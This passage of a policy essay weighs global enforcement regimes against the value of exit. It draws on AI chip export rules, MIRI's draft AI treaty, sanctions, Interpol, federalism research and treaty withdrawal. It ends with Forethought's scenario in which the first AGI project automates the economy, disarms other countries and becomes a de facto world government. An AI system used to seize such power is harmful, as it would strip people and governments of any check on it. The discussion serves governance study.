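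The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rule, wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits (BIS, 2026). The rule applies even if a data centre changes how it uses its chips after buying them, and to owners who had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil and four countries in South-East Asia, because the American government fears that buyers there will pass the chips on.

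Chinese companies can't avoid these controls by opening a foreign subsidiary. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 confirming that an earlier licence requirement covers their subsidiaries in any country. But the controls leave most other kinds of exit open. The companies' engineers can still emigrate, and the owners can still invest abroad in other things.

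Their purpose differs from that of the regimes Bostrom and MIRI describe, though. Morrison Foerster places the rule within a long American effort to limit China's military and civilian AI. The rule does nothing to stop an American company from building a dangerous system. A government that controls a scarce input can use that control against its rivals as easily as against a common danger.

#### The Manchester Compact

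Britain is proposing something much weaker. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants a deal in 2027 among the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair that year (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). His proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Britain plans to seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

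The G20 has no inspectors and can't make binding law. A compact among its members would barely restrict people who want to leave a country, but it couldn't close a haven if a government refused to cooperate.

### How a narrow regime could widen

These comparisons assume that enforcers do only their assigned job, but a narrow mandate may not be enough to hold them to it. An enforcer that can reliably stop the strongest state from building a forbidden weapon must be able to overpower that state, so it could also do so in a dispute about taxes or elections. Bostrom suggests that a global institution might keep its own nuclear weapons in case a state tried to rearm. The institution could use the same weapons to threaten a state that had broken no weapons rule.

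Under MIRI's draft, members would use their existing forces rather than create a new army. But the draft would give the United States and China a legal basis for using theirs in more places.

Emergencies can also extend a mandate. Under the draft, the head of the coalition's technical body can immediately change the limits on training, chips and research if waiting would be a security risk. The changes lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approves them. This rule restrains an ambitious official but not the two superpowers, which could together amend the whole agreement without any other member's consent. Another country that objected could only make recommendations, or withdraw and lose its chips.

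Enforcers may also have good reasons to expand a regime. If new methods let people train dangerous systems on home computers, the old limits would no longer work, and officials who said they needed stronger powers would be right. A regime could therefore become much more intrusive without anyone intending to abuse it.

#### The Kadi case

The United Nations' sanctions against al-Qaeda began as an attempt to close a haven. In 1999 the Security Council ordered all countries to freeze the Taliban's funds because the Taliban were sheltering Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan. A year later it extended the order to bin Laden's associates. In January 2002, after the September 11 attacks and the fall of the Taliban government, the Council removed the link to Afghanistan so the sanctions could cover people and groups anywhere.

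Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe, was put on the UN sanctions list in October 2001. He got no hearing and couldn't see the evidence against him. Moving his money wouldn't have helped, because every UN member had to freeze it. In 2005 a European Union court largely declined to review the Security Council's orders. The EU's highest court disagreed in 2008 and annulled the EU measure against him, mainly because he had been unable to defend himself. The EU then gave him a brief summary of the reasons and froze his assets again. The UN removed him from the list in 2012, and he won his last EU case in 2013.

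Pressure from the courts contributed to several reforms. By 2010 the Security Council's sanctions committee had reviewed all 488 names on the list and removed 45. The Council also created an independent ombudsperson to examine requests for removal. Since 2011, when the ombudsperson recommends removing someone, the person comes off the list unless every committee member objects or the Council overrules the recommendation. About 60 people had come off the list this way by the early 2020s, but the procedure doesn't cover the UN's other sanctions lists.

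Kadi's case took almost 12 years, even though a powerful court ruled in his favor. The court could help because the Security Council depended on European governments to freeze his money. If the Council had controlled the banks and police itself, it could have ignored the judgment.

#### Interpol and political opponents

Interpol connects the police forces of 196 countries but cannot arrest anyone. A government can ask it to issue a red notice, a request to police worldwide to find a wanted person and hold them for possible extradition. Each country decides how to respond. Interpol issued about 1,400 red notices in 2001 and almost 13,000 in 2016, partly because an online system had made them easier to request. Its constitution forbids political activity, and most notices concern ordinary crimes, but some governments have used them against opponents. Nobody knows exactly how often this happens,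 but if 2 per cent of the 2016 notices were abusive, they would have affected about 260 people.

Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer who had fled Bahrain, had refugee status in Australia. When he flew to Thailand for his honeymoon in November 2018, Thai police arrested him because of an Interpol red notice that Bahrain had requested. Interpol cancelled it within days because its rules don't allow red notices against refugees at the request of the country they fled. Thailand still held him for more than two months before letting him return to Australia after an international campaign.

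Interpol had adopted its policy on refugees in 2015. In 2016 it set up a task force to check requests, and in 2017 new rules made the decisions of its complaints commission binding. These reforms give victims a better chance, but they didn't keep al-Araibi out of prison. A cancelled notice can also remain in national police databases.

In this case, a member government misused a system that other countries rely on for good reasons; Interpol wasn't trying to expand its own power. A regime that hunted people for making dangerous germs would be open to the same abuse, and suspects would get much less benefit of the doubt. Interpol can cancel a questionable notice because one escaped fraudster does limited harm. If a suspect might be able to kill billions, police would have a strong reason to arrest first and check the evidence later. A ruler could exploit this by accusing an opponent of making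 such a germ.

### Why the inspection bodies have stayed narrow

Defenders of global enforcement can point out that the IAEA has inspected nuclear facilities for almost seventy years without trying to run any country's schools or elections. The OPCW has existed since 1997 and still deals only with chemical weapons.

An organisation can become better at a narrow job without taking on a different one. The IAEA and the OPCW have both gained stronger powers within their own fields. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared nuclear material in countries that accept it. In 2018 the OPCW's members gave it the power to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

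But the IAEA and the OPCW are in a poor position to rule governments because they depend so heavily on them. Neither can enter a building by force. When North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, the IAEA could do little except report it to the Security Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member country, yet no member used this power in the treaty's first 25 years. Powerful members can also control the inspection bodies. In 2002 the United States persuaded the OPCW's members to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani, a decision that an international tribunal later ruled unlawful.

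UNSCOM, the commission that the UN created to disarm Iraq after the Gulf War, is the closest example of an inspection body with force behind it. Iraq had to give it access to any site, and American and British aircraft were ready to strike. UNSCOM destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons that Iraq might otherwise have kept. When Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998, American and British aircraft bombed it for four days. They hit suspected weapons sites, but also the forces that kept Saddam Hussein in power. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to listen in on his security forces.

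Scher and colleagues cite that bombing as a precedent for the attacks their draft would allow. It also shows that countries enforcing a weapons ban may use the opportunity for other purposes. Iraq was a defeated dictatorship that had lied to inspectors, so other armed inspection regimes might go differently. But the case resembles the regimes Bostrom and MIRI have in mind more closely than the IAEA does, because those regimes also need to overcome a government that refuses to cooperate.

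The subject matter probably also helped keep the inspectors' mandate narrow. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and identify nerve gas, so a government would find it hard to claim that their mandate covers a newspaper office. In biology and software, prohibited work is harder to separate from ordinary research.

Premise 5 is false for inspection of a few materials, and largely false for control of a scarce input as long as the enforcers do only that. It is mostly true for constant surveillance of everyone, even if separate governments survive, because the people who most need to leave could seldom do so unnoticed. A regime could also move from one category to another. If a narrow regime had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of turning into a general authority, it would have a 39 per cent chance of doing so within a century. Nobody knows the real annual chance, but it is probably higher for a regime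 with its own armed force than for inspectors who need a government's permission to enter.

People who value exit therefore have a reason to support some global controls early. While a dangerous technology still depends on rare materials or expensive chips, enforcers can guard those and leave most people alone. If governments wait until anyone can make it at home, constant surveillance may be the only enforcement that works.

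## Dividing powers between a world authority and its members

Premise 6 is that no federal design would keep enough of the protections people get from having many governments. A federation can try to keep them by reserving powers for its members, or by leaving people and states a way to leave. Every existing federation reserves powers. Whether this would work for a world authority depends on who decides what the members can't manage alone, and on who could stop the authority from taking more power.

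### Subsidiarity as a limit and as a licence

In 1931, Pope Pius XI gave the classic statement of subsidiarity: it is unjust for a larger body to take over work that smaller ones can do, and the larger body should help them instead of absorbing them. The European Union later made the principle law. Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU has only the powers its members have given it. Where it shares a power with them, it may act only if the members can't sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the EU can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action. A separate rule, proportionality, bars the EU from doing more than the aim requires.

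Suppose rivers become safe once governments remove 80 per cent of a pollutant. If national governments can remove 85 per cent and the EU could remove 95, the EU cannot act under the principle of subsidiarity, because its members can already do enough. EU Reporter (2025) gives the common shorthand that the EU acts only when it is more effective than national governments. Under that version, the EU could take over the rivers because it would remove more of the pollutant.

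A national parliament can invoke subsidiarity to restrain the centre, by demanding proof that separate countries have failed, but central officials can also invoke it to justify acting, because no country can fully solve a problem that crosses its borders. Sweden's parliament objected to common EU rules on river traffic information. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) defends them partly on the grounds that more than 75 per cent of inland shipping in the EU crosses a border. Hungary's parliament objected to a proposal on lobbying for foreign governments, arguing that national rules were good enough. The Commission, which proposes EU laws, replied that common rules would prevent a race to the bottom. If the centre can always give that answer, subsidiarity allows it to end most competition between governments.

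For a technology like "easy nukes", the principle of subsidiarity would hardly limit a world authority. Separate states can't prevent misuse of the technology if some of them act as havens, so the authority could claim whatever powers it needed. Proportionality would protect people better, because it would forbid constant surveillance wherever guarding a few machines or materials was enough.

### Who can take a power back

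In a decentralised state, the central government gives powers to lower governments and can take them back. In 1986 the British Parliament abolished the Greater London Council, the capital's elected government, and Londoners had no legal way to prevent this.

A federation gives its members firmer protection. Watts (2005), in *Comparative Conclusions*, describes it as two or more orders of government within a constitutional framework, one for shared rule and the others for regional or local self-rule. No order can normally change the division of powers alone. An amendment to the United States constitution, for example, needs the approval of three-quarters of the states.

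Subsidiarity is a test for deciding which level of government should use a power, so its effect depends on who applies it. In the EU, the lawmakers who want to act apply it first, and the EU's own court makes the final ruling. A federation can adopt subsidiarity, but so can a decentralised state whose central government can still ignore it.

In a polycentric system, no single government gave the others their powers, so none can take them back. The political scientists Vincent Ostrom and Robert Warren developed the idea with Charles Tiebout in a 1961 article on American cities. Reformers at the time saw the dozens of overlapping councils and service districts around a big city as chaos, and wanted to merge them. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren replied that independent governments can work as a system if they compete, sign contracts with one another and have some way to settle disputes. When Lakewood,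 California, became a city in 1954, for example, it bought policing from Los Angeles County instead of creating its own force. The right size for a government also depends on the task, since a playground serves one neighbourhood while smog covers a whole valley.

Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested part of this argument in the 1970s by comparing three small towns around Indianapolis that had their own police with similar neighbourhoods that the big city force patrolled. Residents of the small towns generally reported better service. Later work covering many American cities found that small departments did well at patrolling, while large ones were better suited to services such as crime laboratories.

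These cities don't show that a polycentric world would be orderly, because California's legislature and courts stood above Lakewood and Los Angeles County and could enforce their contract. Elinor Ostrom also argued for a polycentric approach to climate change, in which cities and countries act without waiting for a global treaty. That approach suits emissions, because each cut helps regardless of what others do, but it would leave havens for people making engineered germs.

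### Four designs for the world

Thomas Pogge, a German philosopher, wants to divide final authority among several levels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his world government would have its own means of enforcing the law and the final say in some fields, while states would keep it in others. A would-be tyrant would have to capture more than one level. An objection that goes back to Thomas Hobbes is that somebody must decide where one field ends and another begins, and whoever does is the true sovereign. Pogge answered in 1992 that federal countries have divided authority for two centuries without an unlimited ruler to settle such questions. He also thinks strong supranational institutions will become possible only once most states are stable democracies.

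The German philosopher Otfried Höffe proposes a "subsidiary world republic" in *Democracy in an Age of Globalisation* (2007). States would remain the main governments, regional unions such as the EU would handle what states could not, and the world republic would do only what neither could. Its main tasks would be keeping the peace and setting fair conditions for world trade. One chamber of its parliament would represent citizens and the other would represent states. Because the republic could use force, its members would depend heavily on how it judged which tasks were beyond states and regional unions.

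Daniel Deudney, an American political scientist, rejects a world state. In *Bounding Power* (2007) he uses the word "negarchy" for an order in which governments restrain one another without a ruler above them. His model is the early United States, which had a small federal army while the states kept their own militias. Nuclear powers would similarly bind themselves through arms control agreements that each can verify. Countries would remain independent in most other matters. But the American version ended in civil war in 1861, and mutual restraint offers no sure way to deal with a country that refuses to join.

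The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö takes nearly the opposite view. In *Global Democracy* (2008) he argues that shared sovereignty won't work, because states with armies will ignore any global body that can't force them to obey. He wants a sovereign world government answerable to a parliament elected by everyone on Earth. This government could leave many matters to countries but could also take them back, so by the test above his design is decentralised rather than federal. Voters would be the main safeguard. In *From Despotism to Democracy* (2023) he accepts that a world government may have to begin as a despotism and become democratic later. That is very risky, because nobody outside the government could make the despots keep their promise to democratise.

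| Design | Exit | Competition | Variety | Outside correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pogge: authority divided among levels | Between states, but not from global rules | Kept in the fields left to states | Kept in those fields | Partly kept, since levels can resist each other |
| Höffe: subsidiary world republic | Between states, but not from the republic | Kept under common trade rules | Kept where lower levels manage well enough | Kept against states, lost against the republic |
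| Deudney: mutual restraint | Kept | Kept, except in weapons | Kept, except in weapons | Kept, if other states are willing |
| Tännsjö: sovereign world democracy | Between provinces, if allowed | If allowed | If allowed | Lost |

The designs that keep the most protections are the least able to close every haven. William Scheuerman argues that some proposals for global institutions short of a world state end up copying a state's core features. The constructivist scholar Alexander Wendt thinks a world state could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members, and would not have to abolish national armies. Those armies matter because members can use them to defend their reserved powers.

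### The yellow card in the European Union

Since 2009, national parliaments have had eight weeks to send a "reasoned opinion" objecting to a draft EU law that they think breaches subsidiarity. Each country has two votes, split between the chambers if its parliament has two. If the objections reach a third of the votes, now 18 of 54, the Commission has to review the draft, though it can still keep it if it gives reasons. This is called a "yellow card". For police and criminal justice, the threshold is a quarter, or 14 votes. An "orange card" requires more than half the votes and gives the EU's own lawmakers an early chance to reject the draft.

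National parliaments have triggered three yellow cards and no orange ones, according to the European Parliament (2025). The first, in 2012, was against a proposal on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew it but denied that the proposal breached subsidiarity, and it had too little support to pass anyway. The Commission kept the other two proposals. A smaller group of countries created a European prosecutor's office in 2017 despite the second card, and new rules on the pay of workers posted abroad became law in 2018 despite the third.

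Parliaments also object less often than they used to, sending 84 reasoned opinions in 2013 and 14 in 2024, six of them from Sweden. The most unpopular proposal of 2024, on how to calculate the taxable profits of large companies, drew objections worth only six votes. The European Commission points out that it made fewer proposals in 2024 because a new Commission was taking office, and part of the longer decline may mean that fewer proposals overstepped. But reaching 18 votes requires objections from at least nine countries within eight weeks, which is hard to organise.

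The European Parliament considers the procedure too cumbersome and has proposed allowing 12 weeks. The Commission opposes lowering the threshold, which it says would require a treaty change, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*.

The EU's highest court has given subsidiarity little force either. It had never annulled a law for breaching the principle when the French National Assembly challenged an asylum law in 2024, becoming the first national chamber to seek an annulment on that ground. The court has been stricter about proportionality. In October 2024 it struck down a rule that would have made lorries return to their home country every eight weeks, because the lawmakers couldn't show what information they had used to judge its effects. A world constitution could copy that approach, since judges can more easily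 check whether an authority has evidence for a new power than decide which level of government would use it best.

### Two centuries of centralisation

Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*, measured how the division of lawmaking power in six older federations changed between their founding and 2010. For each decade, they scored 22 policy areas from 1 (only the central government makes the law) to 7 (only the members do).

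| Federation | At its founding | Changes that moved power to the centre | Average lawmaking score in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Highly decentralised | 89% of lawmaking changes | About 3 |
| Australia | Fairly decentralised | All lawmaking changes | About 3 |
| Switzerland | Highly decentralised | All lawmaking changes | About 3 |
| Canada | Much more centralised | Half of lawmaking and administrative changes | About 4 |

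On these scores, Canada became slightly less centralised over its whole history, although its lawmaking moved back towards the centre in the later twentieth century. Somin, by contrast, lists Canada among the countries where central power has grown. Switzerland's lawmaking powers followed much the same path as America's, despite its reputation for local self-rule. Germany and India, the other two federations, started out more centralised and changed less.

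The changes were mostly gradual. More than three-quarters of the shifts in lawmaking power moved a policy area by only one point. Central governments often used money to extend their influence. In 1942 the Australian government took over income tax to pay for the war, and kept it afterwards. In 1984 the United States Congress threatened to withhold some road funding from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and within a few years every state had complied. Wars and economic crises sped up centralisation in some cases, but Dardanelli and colleagues find only mild support for treating them as a main cause.

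They found that formal rules made little difference to the direction or size of the change, which is their most discouraging result for anyone writing a world constitution. Australia, Switzerland and the United States all reserve unassigned powers to their members, yet all three centralised heavily, while Canada, which does not, resisted centralisation. Swiss and Australian voters have to approve constitutional changes in referendums, which blocked some transfers of power but not the general trend. Courts mattered more, though their rulings seldom differed much from public opinion.

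Canada seems to have resisted centralisation because it has a few large provinces with loosely connected economies and strong identities, above all French-speaking Quebec. The members of a world federation would have even stronger national identities, which is a good reason to doubt that it would centralise as the United States did. But it would have far more members than Canada, and many would be too small to bargain with the central government alone.

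Centralisation can happen with voters' consent, as much of it did in Switzerland. Central power can also end local misrule, as when the US federal government forced southern states to dismantle racial segregation in the 1960s. The Center for the Study of Federalism reports that the researchers who conducted the six-country study still consider federalism an effective defence against would-be authoritarians.

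These federations also kept some of their variety. In 2010 their members still had most of the control over schools and policing. But members increasingly carry out laws that the centre has made, a trend Mueller and Fenna (2022) find in the United States, Switzerland, India and Australia. This leaves members with fewer policy choices but gives them a way to resist, because a centre that relies on their officials can't easily act without them, as the Security Council found in the Kadi case.

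### Limits that members enforce themselves

If written rules don't hold by themselves, somebody has to penalize those who break them. The American political scientist William Riker argued in 1964 that politicians form federations as a bargain, usually because they face a military threat or see a chance to expand. De Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast (2007) explain in *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* that the bargain then faces two opposite dangers. Guarding against one makes the other worse, because a strong centre may overwhelm its members, while a weak one can't stop them from enjoying the benefits without doing their share.

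A federation is self-enforcing if the centre and the members each do better by keeping to the bargain than by breaking it. De Figueiredo (2005), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, argues that a constitution helps by setting out when the members should act together against the centre.

Suppose a federation has ten members, and the centre illegally takes 3 units from each of them every year. Each member that resists gives up 1 unit, and resistance works only if at least six members take part. If six resist together, each gives up 1 unit and saves 3. A member that resists with fewer than five others loses both the 1 and the 3, so each may wait for the rest to act. A clear rule, such as a ban on central taxes on land, helps because breaking it gives all the members the same signal to resist.

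The centre can avoid resistance by choosing its victims. Suppose it takes 3 a year from each of only four of the ten members, so that resistance needs help from at least two of the others to work. If the victims change at random each year, every member expects to lose 1.2 a year, so it is worth giving up 1 once to stop the practice. If the centre always picks the same four, the other six have no selfish reason to help. A world authority could take from a few unpopular states this way for a long time.

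Russia shows how easily members can fail to act together. In the 1990s President Boris Yeltsin signed separate power-sharing treaties with more than forty regions, so each had its own terms to defend. In 2004, after terrorists attacked a school in Beslan, Vladimir Putin ended the direct election of regional governors and began nominating them himself, and the regions put up no joint resistance.

The states in the early United States also failed to unite against a federal law, but voters provided another check. In 1798 Congress made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the government. Virginia and Kentucky declared the law unconstitutional and asked the other states to join them, but none did. In the election of 1800, voters voted out the party that had passed it.

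In *Valuing Exit Options*, Bednar (2006) identifies five safeguards: elections, the division of power within the central government, courts, political parties that link national and local politicians, and retaliation between governments. She argues that the first four can target the offender precisely but are too mild to prevent major breaches. Retaliation, which ranges from trade barriers to civil war, is less precise but can hurt enough to deter a government.

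In her model, each government, including the central one, chooses how far to break the rules. This choice, x, runs from 0 for full compliance to 1. Nobody sees x directly. The governments see only a noisy sign of how much cheating there is in total, and they all retaliate when it passes a threshold. In the simplest version, each government ends up choosing

x = m(1 − α) / (NδQ).

Here N is the number of governments, Q is the loss each suffers from retaliation, and δ is the weight they give to the next period. The noise in the sign ranges from −m to m, and α is the benefit every government gets from each unit of compliance. If N is 3, m is 1, α is 0.7 and δ is 0.9, x is about 6 per cent when Q is 2 and about 22 per cent when Q is 0.5. Some cheating always remains, because small breaches are hard to detect and constant retaliation would do more harm than it prevented.

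The formula also implies that each government cheats less as N grows, which would favour a federation with 200 members. But Bednar notes that a larger membership may also be harder to monitor. A more worrying implication for a world authority is that if the members can't hurt the centre much, Q is small for the centre, and it has little reason to stay within its powers.

### What would be different about a world federation

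A world federation would have no foreign enemy. If Riker is right, this removes a common motive for joining a federation and a common reason for expanding the centre's powers. The six-country study suggests that the lack of an enemy would limit centralisation only modestly, since much past centralisation took place without wars. Fear of a catastrophic technology could also replace fear of an enemy.

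If members of a world federation resisted the central authority, they could get help only from one another, because there would be no outside states. When the American colonies rebelled against Britain, France sent them money, soldiers and a fleet.

Whether members could resist together depends on how strong the authority has to be. Suppose the members' armed forces add up to 100, the strongest member has 35, and the authority has 40 of its own. The authority could overpower any single member, but the strongest could defeat it with allies that have more than 5 between them. If the authority must also be able to defeat the three strongest members at once, and they have 55 together, it needs more than 55, while all the other members combined have only 45. An authority strong enough to stop any likely alliance therefore leaves very little room for joint resistance. If it alone had nuclear weapons,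 as Bostrom suggests a global institution might, these comparisons would hardly matter.

The usual form of retaliation would also be dangerous. In Bednar's model, governments punish a breach by breaking the rules themselves for a while. In a federation whose main rule is a ban on engineered germs, that could mean letting the laboratories reopen. The members would need ways to punish the authority without weakening the ban, such as cutting its budget for other work or refusing to make arrests on its behalf. The United States held back some of its payments to the United Nations in the 1980s and 1990s to force changes in how the UN spent money. But only a large contributor can apply that pressure alone, and neither tactic would work against an authority with its own taxes and police.

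On the division of powers, premise 6 is too strong. A federal design could probably preserve much competition and variety for generations, since existing federations have centralised slowly and still leave important work to their members. Dividing powers would not by itself let anyone escape the authority or bring in help from outside. It also probably would not stop a determined authority unless the members kept enough money and force to resist together, and an authority built to suppress catastrophic technologies would have strong reasons to take both away.

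## Keeping ways out: free movement, withdrawal and several enforcers

A world constitution could also try to protect exit itself by opening the borders between members, letting members leave, making the authority's powers expire, or dividing enforcement among several bodies that watch one another. But somebody making a forbidden weapon may be able to use the same ways out as a dissident or an unhappy country.

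### Open borders inside a world state

A world authority could abolish border controls between its members, and a family in Lagos could then move to Toronto as easily as a family in Texas moves to Ohio. This would give provincial governments more reason to treat people well, but not the authority.

In his essay for the Cato Institute, Somin concedes that this might increase foot voting, but his concession covers only matters that the members still control. People can't escape a tax by moving if the authority sets it everywhere. Somin would rather expand migration rights through agreements between countries, which don't require a world state. But rich countries could have signed such agreements at any time, and few have opened their borders to people from poor ones. An authority able to overrule rich countries might do far more for foot voting than treaties have.

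The European Union shows that open borders can work between separate countries. Its citizens can work in any member country without a permit, and about 14 million of them, or 3 per cent of the EU's population, live in a member country other than their own. One speaker in *A Brief Chat on World Government* imagines something similar for the world, with a coordinating body above small states that compete fiercely, preferably only in business, culture and sport.

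Somin worries that a world government might keep internal barriers to movement, as many countries do. China is the largest example. In 1958 it gave every household an official place of registration, and for about two decades city shops sold rationed grain mainly to registered residents, so a farmer who moved without permission had trouble getting food. People can now move for work, but in big cities registered residents still have better access to state schools and health insurance. The 2020 census counted about 376 million people living away from their place of registration.

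In 2003 police in Guangzhou detained Sun Zhigang, a young designer who couldn't show a temporary residence permit. He died after a beating in custody, and the central government abolished that form of detention a few months later. Many Chinese cities now compete for university graduates by offering them quick registration, while poorer migrants often have to wait. Competition helps people who already have good alternatives the most, as it did in Mexico before 1929.

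Even a constitutional right to move may not keep borders open in an emergency. Australia's constitution guarantees free movement between its states, but in April 2020 Western Australia closed its border to other Australians because of COVID-19. The High Court upheld the closure, and the state did not fully reopen until March 2022. The policy probably saved lives. An authority responsible for preventing engineered pandemics could often have an equally good reason to stop people from moving.

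Open borders help fugitives less than other migrants, because members of a union usually agree to return one another's suspects. US law let slave owners recapture people who had escaped to free states. After Congress strengthened that law in 1850, thousands went on to Canada, where it didn't apply. In the EU, members rarely consider asylum claims from one another's citizens, because a protocol in force since 1999 treats every member as a safe country.

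Some refuge remains if courts can refuse extradition requests. Carles Puigdemont, the Catalan president whose government declared independence from Spain in 2017, fled to Belgium. German police arrested him in 2018 on a Spanish warrant, but a German court refused to extradite him for rebellion. Spain withdrew the warrant rather than try him only for misusing public money. A right of asylum inside a world state would need courts that could refuse extradition and an authority that obeyed their rulings.

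Free movement is easy to combine with a global ban, since people who move are still under it.

### When a member can leave

Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union lets any member leave by giving notice. The two sides then have two years to agree on terms, unless all the members extend the deadline. Britain gave notice in March 2017, after a referendum, and left in January 2020 without anyone trying to stop it by force.

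Leaving the European Union was still expensive for Britain. The country's official budget forecaster assumes that leaving will reduce long-run productivity by 4 per cent. It also became harder for British citizens to move abroad, because they lost the automatic right to live and work in 26 countries.

A right to leave can weaken a union even if nobody uses it. Bednar extends the model in which governments deter cheating by retaliating against one another. Retaliation hurts every member for a while, so members are most tempted to leave just as retaliation begins. Japan, for example, gave notice in 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations, a month after the League condemned its conquest of Manchuria.

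Suppose that belonging to a well-run union is worth 100 to each member in normal times, but only 70 at the start of a period of retaliation. The members could agree to milder retaliation, which would raise the 70 to at most 80. But governments would then cheat more, which would reduce the value of membership in normal times to 90. The outcome depends on how much a member could get by leaving.

| Value of leaving | What happens | What each member gets in normal times |
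|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | Nobody would leave, so members can retaliate fully | 100 |
| 70 to 80 | Members soften retaliation to keep everyone in | Between 90 and 100 |
| 80 to 100 | Members would leave when retaliation began, so no stable union is possible | The value of leaving |
| Above 100 | Members do better outside | The value of leaving |

In the two middle rows, having a way out makes every member worse off. When the value of leaving rises just past 80, each member's result drops from 90 to 80. Bednar therefore recommends that members of a worthwhile union lower the value of leaving as far as they can. She also thinks the result supports Hirschman's original view that exit weakens voice, at least where voice means getting other governments to keep their promises.

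This advice depends on the union staying worthwhile. If a world authority became a tyranny, membership might be worth only 20 to a member that could get 60 by leaving. Members therefore want leaving to be unattractive while the authority behaves well and possible once it doesn't. A constitution could allow withdrawal only after an independent court found that the authority had broken its charter, but this would give a would-be tyrant a strong reason to take over the court first.

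### Leaving everything except the ban

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its members the right to leave the ban itself. A country may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The drafters copied this from the 1963 treaty against most nuclear tests, but Nielsen and Simpson (2004) show that they added requirements to notify the UN Security Council and explain what the events are. The clause doesn't give the Council the power to reject the explanation.

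North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but suspended the notice just before it took effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again. According to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), it claimed that the earlier notice still counted and that it didn't need to give a new one. A month later the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council for breaking its inspection agreement. The Council did not punish the withdrawal, and North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

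A country can also gain leverage by threatening to leave. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate over leaving the treaty in Iran, which the United States and Israel had attacked earlier that year. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, but that it was committed to resuming its obligations. On 23 November the Russian newspaper *Parlamentskaya Gazeta* (2026), citing Iran's Fars news agency, reported that the Iranian parliament was ready to pass a withdrawal law quickly if Iran's leaders decided to leave.

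North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or roughly one departure for every 8,000 years of membership, added up across all members. At that rate, a ban with 200 members would have about a 90 per cent chance of losing at least one within a century. One case is a poor basis for an estimate, but a ban on a germ that could kill billions would need a far lower rate, and a right to leave would defeat it.

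A right to leave everything except inspection might not carry the same risk. A country could withdraw from the authority's courts, budget and common market while inspectors kept their access to its laboratories. Something like this happened when the Soviet Union broke up. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan became independent with Soviet nuclear warheads on their territory, but by the end of 1996 they had sent the warheads to Russia and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as countries without nuclear weapons.

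Ukraine's later history shows the risk of leaving on those terms. In 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. A country that leaves a world authority but stays under its weapons ban could be just as exposed to attack by its former partners or by the authority.

The country could also lose its say over the inspectors unless the constitution let it keep a vote on the ban. Somebody would have to decide what the ban covers, and if the authority could add surveillance of phones and bank accounts to the inspectors' job, a departing country would escape very little. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues likewise keeps its ban in force after a member withdraws. Countries could leave in this way without becoming havens from the ban, but leaving would protect people only if the ban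 stayed narrow.

### Charters that expire

A constitution could give the authority an expiry date instead of letting members leave. The most encouraging precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the deal behind it in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States wanted a quick success in the space race, and in 1964 its allies accepted interim terms that gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes in return for a promise to renegotiate.

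Talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent and took management of the system away from an American company. Important decisions had needed some allied support from the start. Both sides had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies could wait for better terms. Forethought cautions that the United States may be less willing to make a similar bargain over AI if it expects its lead to grow.

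The Non-Proliferation Treaty also began with a time limit. It required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend the treaty for a fixed period or indefinitely. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, according to UNODA. That may have been the right decision, but it shows that members can make a temporary commitment permanent without breaking the rules.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) proposes a temporary charter for a much more powerful body. The paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do. The first project to build AGI would decide whose instructions the system follows. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm every other country. That would make it a world government in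 practice, without anyone having voted for one. Forethought thinks this outcome depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated AI progress is, which nobody yet knows.

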